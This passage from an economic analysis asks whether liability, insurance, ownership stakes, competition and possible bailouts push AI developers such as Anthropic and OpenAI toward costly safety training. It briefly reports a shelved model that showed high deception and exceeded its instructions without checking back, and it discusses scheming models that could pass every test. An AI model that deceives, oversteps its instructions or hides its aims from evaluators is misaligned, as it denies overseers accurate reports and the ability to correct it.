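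Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). At the end of June it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and Williams writes that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies that held more. Its share offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The judgment would equal about a tenth of those cash holdings and the offering proceeds combined. OpenAI was planning to go public at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, so it could probably raise $20 billion too.

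These finances strengthen Trout's conclusion that insurance can do little about the largest developers being judgment-proof, or unable to pay for all the harm they are liable for. Insurance helps most when a company can buy cover for losses it could not pay itself. Anthropic can pay up to $20 billion without insurance, and Trout thinks no insurer would cover losses beyond that. Compulsory insurance could still make a real difference for a company like Mistral.

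A developer could pass the test and still be unable to pay for a $1 trillion disaster. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims could not count on getting all of its cash, because suppliers would also have claims under contracts worth about $441 billion that it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The example's $100 billion in reachable assets may therefore be about right for a company with $200 billion in cash.

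### What the owners could lose

The break-even condition leaves out future profits. If damages bankrupt a developer, its creditors take it over and its owners lose those profits. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout describes, call the incentive to avoid this loss a survival motive and show that it can make a company much more careful.

Anthropic's owners have a great deal to lose. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reported the lower value of $1.3 trillion even though the share price had risen to $97, so the two must count the shares differently.

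If the developer in the example were worth $1.3 trillion and damages would wipe out its owners, the safer method would save them 0.1% × 50% × $1.3 trillion, or $650 million a year. Adding the premium saving brings the total to $670 million, which is more than the method costs. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, the total would have been $502.5 million, almost exactly the cost.

Liability may not be necessary. If customers would abandon the developer after a disaster, or a government would shut it down, its owners would lose $1.3 trillion whatever a court decided. The method would then save them an expected $1.3 billion a year, and the threat of damages would add very little to their incentive to use it.

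This is a strong argument that developers already have good reason to train safely, but it assumes that they estimate the risk correctly and that a disaster is the main threat to their company's value. Many people in the industry worry more about falling behind competitors.

### Losing ground to competitors

The owners in the last example have $800 million a year of their gain left after paying for the method. Suppose falling behind competitors would destroy the company's value just as surely as a disaster would. If the method raised the yearly chance of falling behind by only about 0.06 percentage points, the owners would lose the rest of their gain.

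In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that fears weak profits more than lawsuits takes even less care than it would because of the judgment-proof problem alone. Trout thought this described AI start-ups in 2025, when most were losing money quickly. The description fits Anthropic less well now, since the company had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But Williams calculates that Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions to pay for the computing it has ordered, so falling behind could still put its finances at risk.

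Trout's evidence that competition crowds out work on preventing catastrophes dates mostly from 2024 and 2025. He cites reports that developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI. OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 are evidence against his claim. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company says the pauses hurt its competitive position.

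Part of a training choice's cost is business lost to competitors that don't make the same choice. Suppose $400 million of the method's $500 million cost is business that moves to competitors, and the other $100 million is lost because customers buy less when the model is weaker. If every developer used the method, each would lose only the $100 million. Under strict liability each would save $120 million, so each would be $20 million better off.

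Each developer could still gain by secretly dropping the method while the others kept it, because that developer would win business worth far more than $120 million. So liability alone would not get developers to use the method, but it could make them willing to accept a rule that bound them all. A compulsory insurer could impose such a rule. But a premium that only matched each developer's risk would not change the race, as Trout notes, because each developer would still face the same trade-off.

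Developers make a similar point. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind competitors, and it proposes safety checks that would apply to all developers. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts evaluators inside the company but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

### Reputation, bailouts and managers' horizons

Reputation rewards a developer only for safety that customers can see. Customers cannot tell whether a well-behaved model is scheming, so a developer that gave up capability to prevent scheming would simply look less capable until something went wrong.

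A disaster at one company can also hurt its whole industry. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Fear of such a backlash can lead companies to hide what caused an accident. The owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. According to Trout, other plant owners then pressed the two sides to settle. AI developers might also press for a settlement if a lawsuit began to expose how they all trained their models.

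A developer might also expect the government to rescue it. If the government would pay the damages half the time, the example's $50 million saving falls to $25 million. Trout thinks a rescue becomes more likely as politicians come to see AI as vital to the economy and national security. It could also come as cheap loans or government contracts, which are less obvious than a bailout. But he found little sign of such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and a public angry enough to demand strict new rules would be unlikely to accept a rescue.

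Managers may care less about a distant disaster than the owners do. In the example, a chief executive who stays for five years faces about a 1% chance of a disaster, or 0.5% with the safer method. The method would almost certainly make no visible difference before the executive left, while its $2.5 billion cost would appear in the accounts. An insurance discount would also appear there each year, but $20 million would offset only 4% of the method's $500 million annual cost.

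Anthropic's structure partly protects its managers from short-term pressure. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Managers can therefore accept a costly training choice without fearing that shareholders will remove them, but they are not obliged to. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the trust seems to serve good corporate governance more than AI safety.

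### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI accepted a loss of this kind in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, although no court ruling forced it to. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. A developer that considered only the expected damages in the break-even condition might well have released it.

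OpenAI may have given up little by delaying the model, however. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, as Gangwar notes, so its customers already had new models to buy. The company had other reasons to be cautious. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have lost customers by selling it. Fear of future lawsuits could also have influenced the decision, even without a ruling.

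Withholding one finished model also does not show that OpenAI would accept a weaker model every year, giving up 1% of its revenue indefinitely, to train its models more safely. Nor does it show what the company would do about a model that successfully hid its aims, because OpenAI's researchers could see GPT-6.1 Astra misbehave. They would have had no reason to cancel the release of a scheming model that passed every test.
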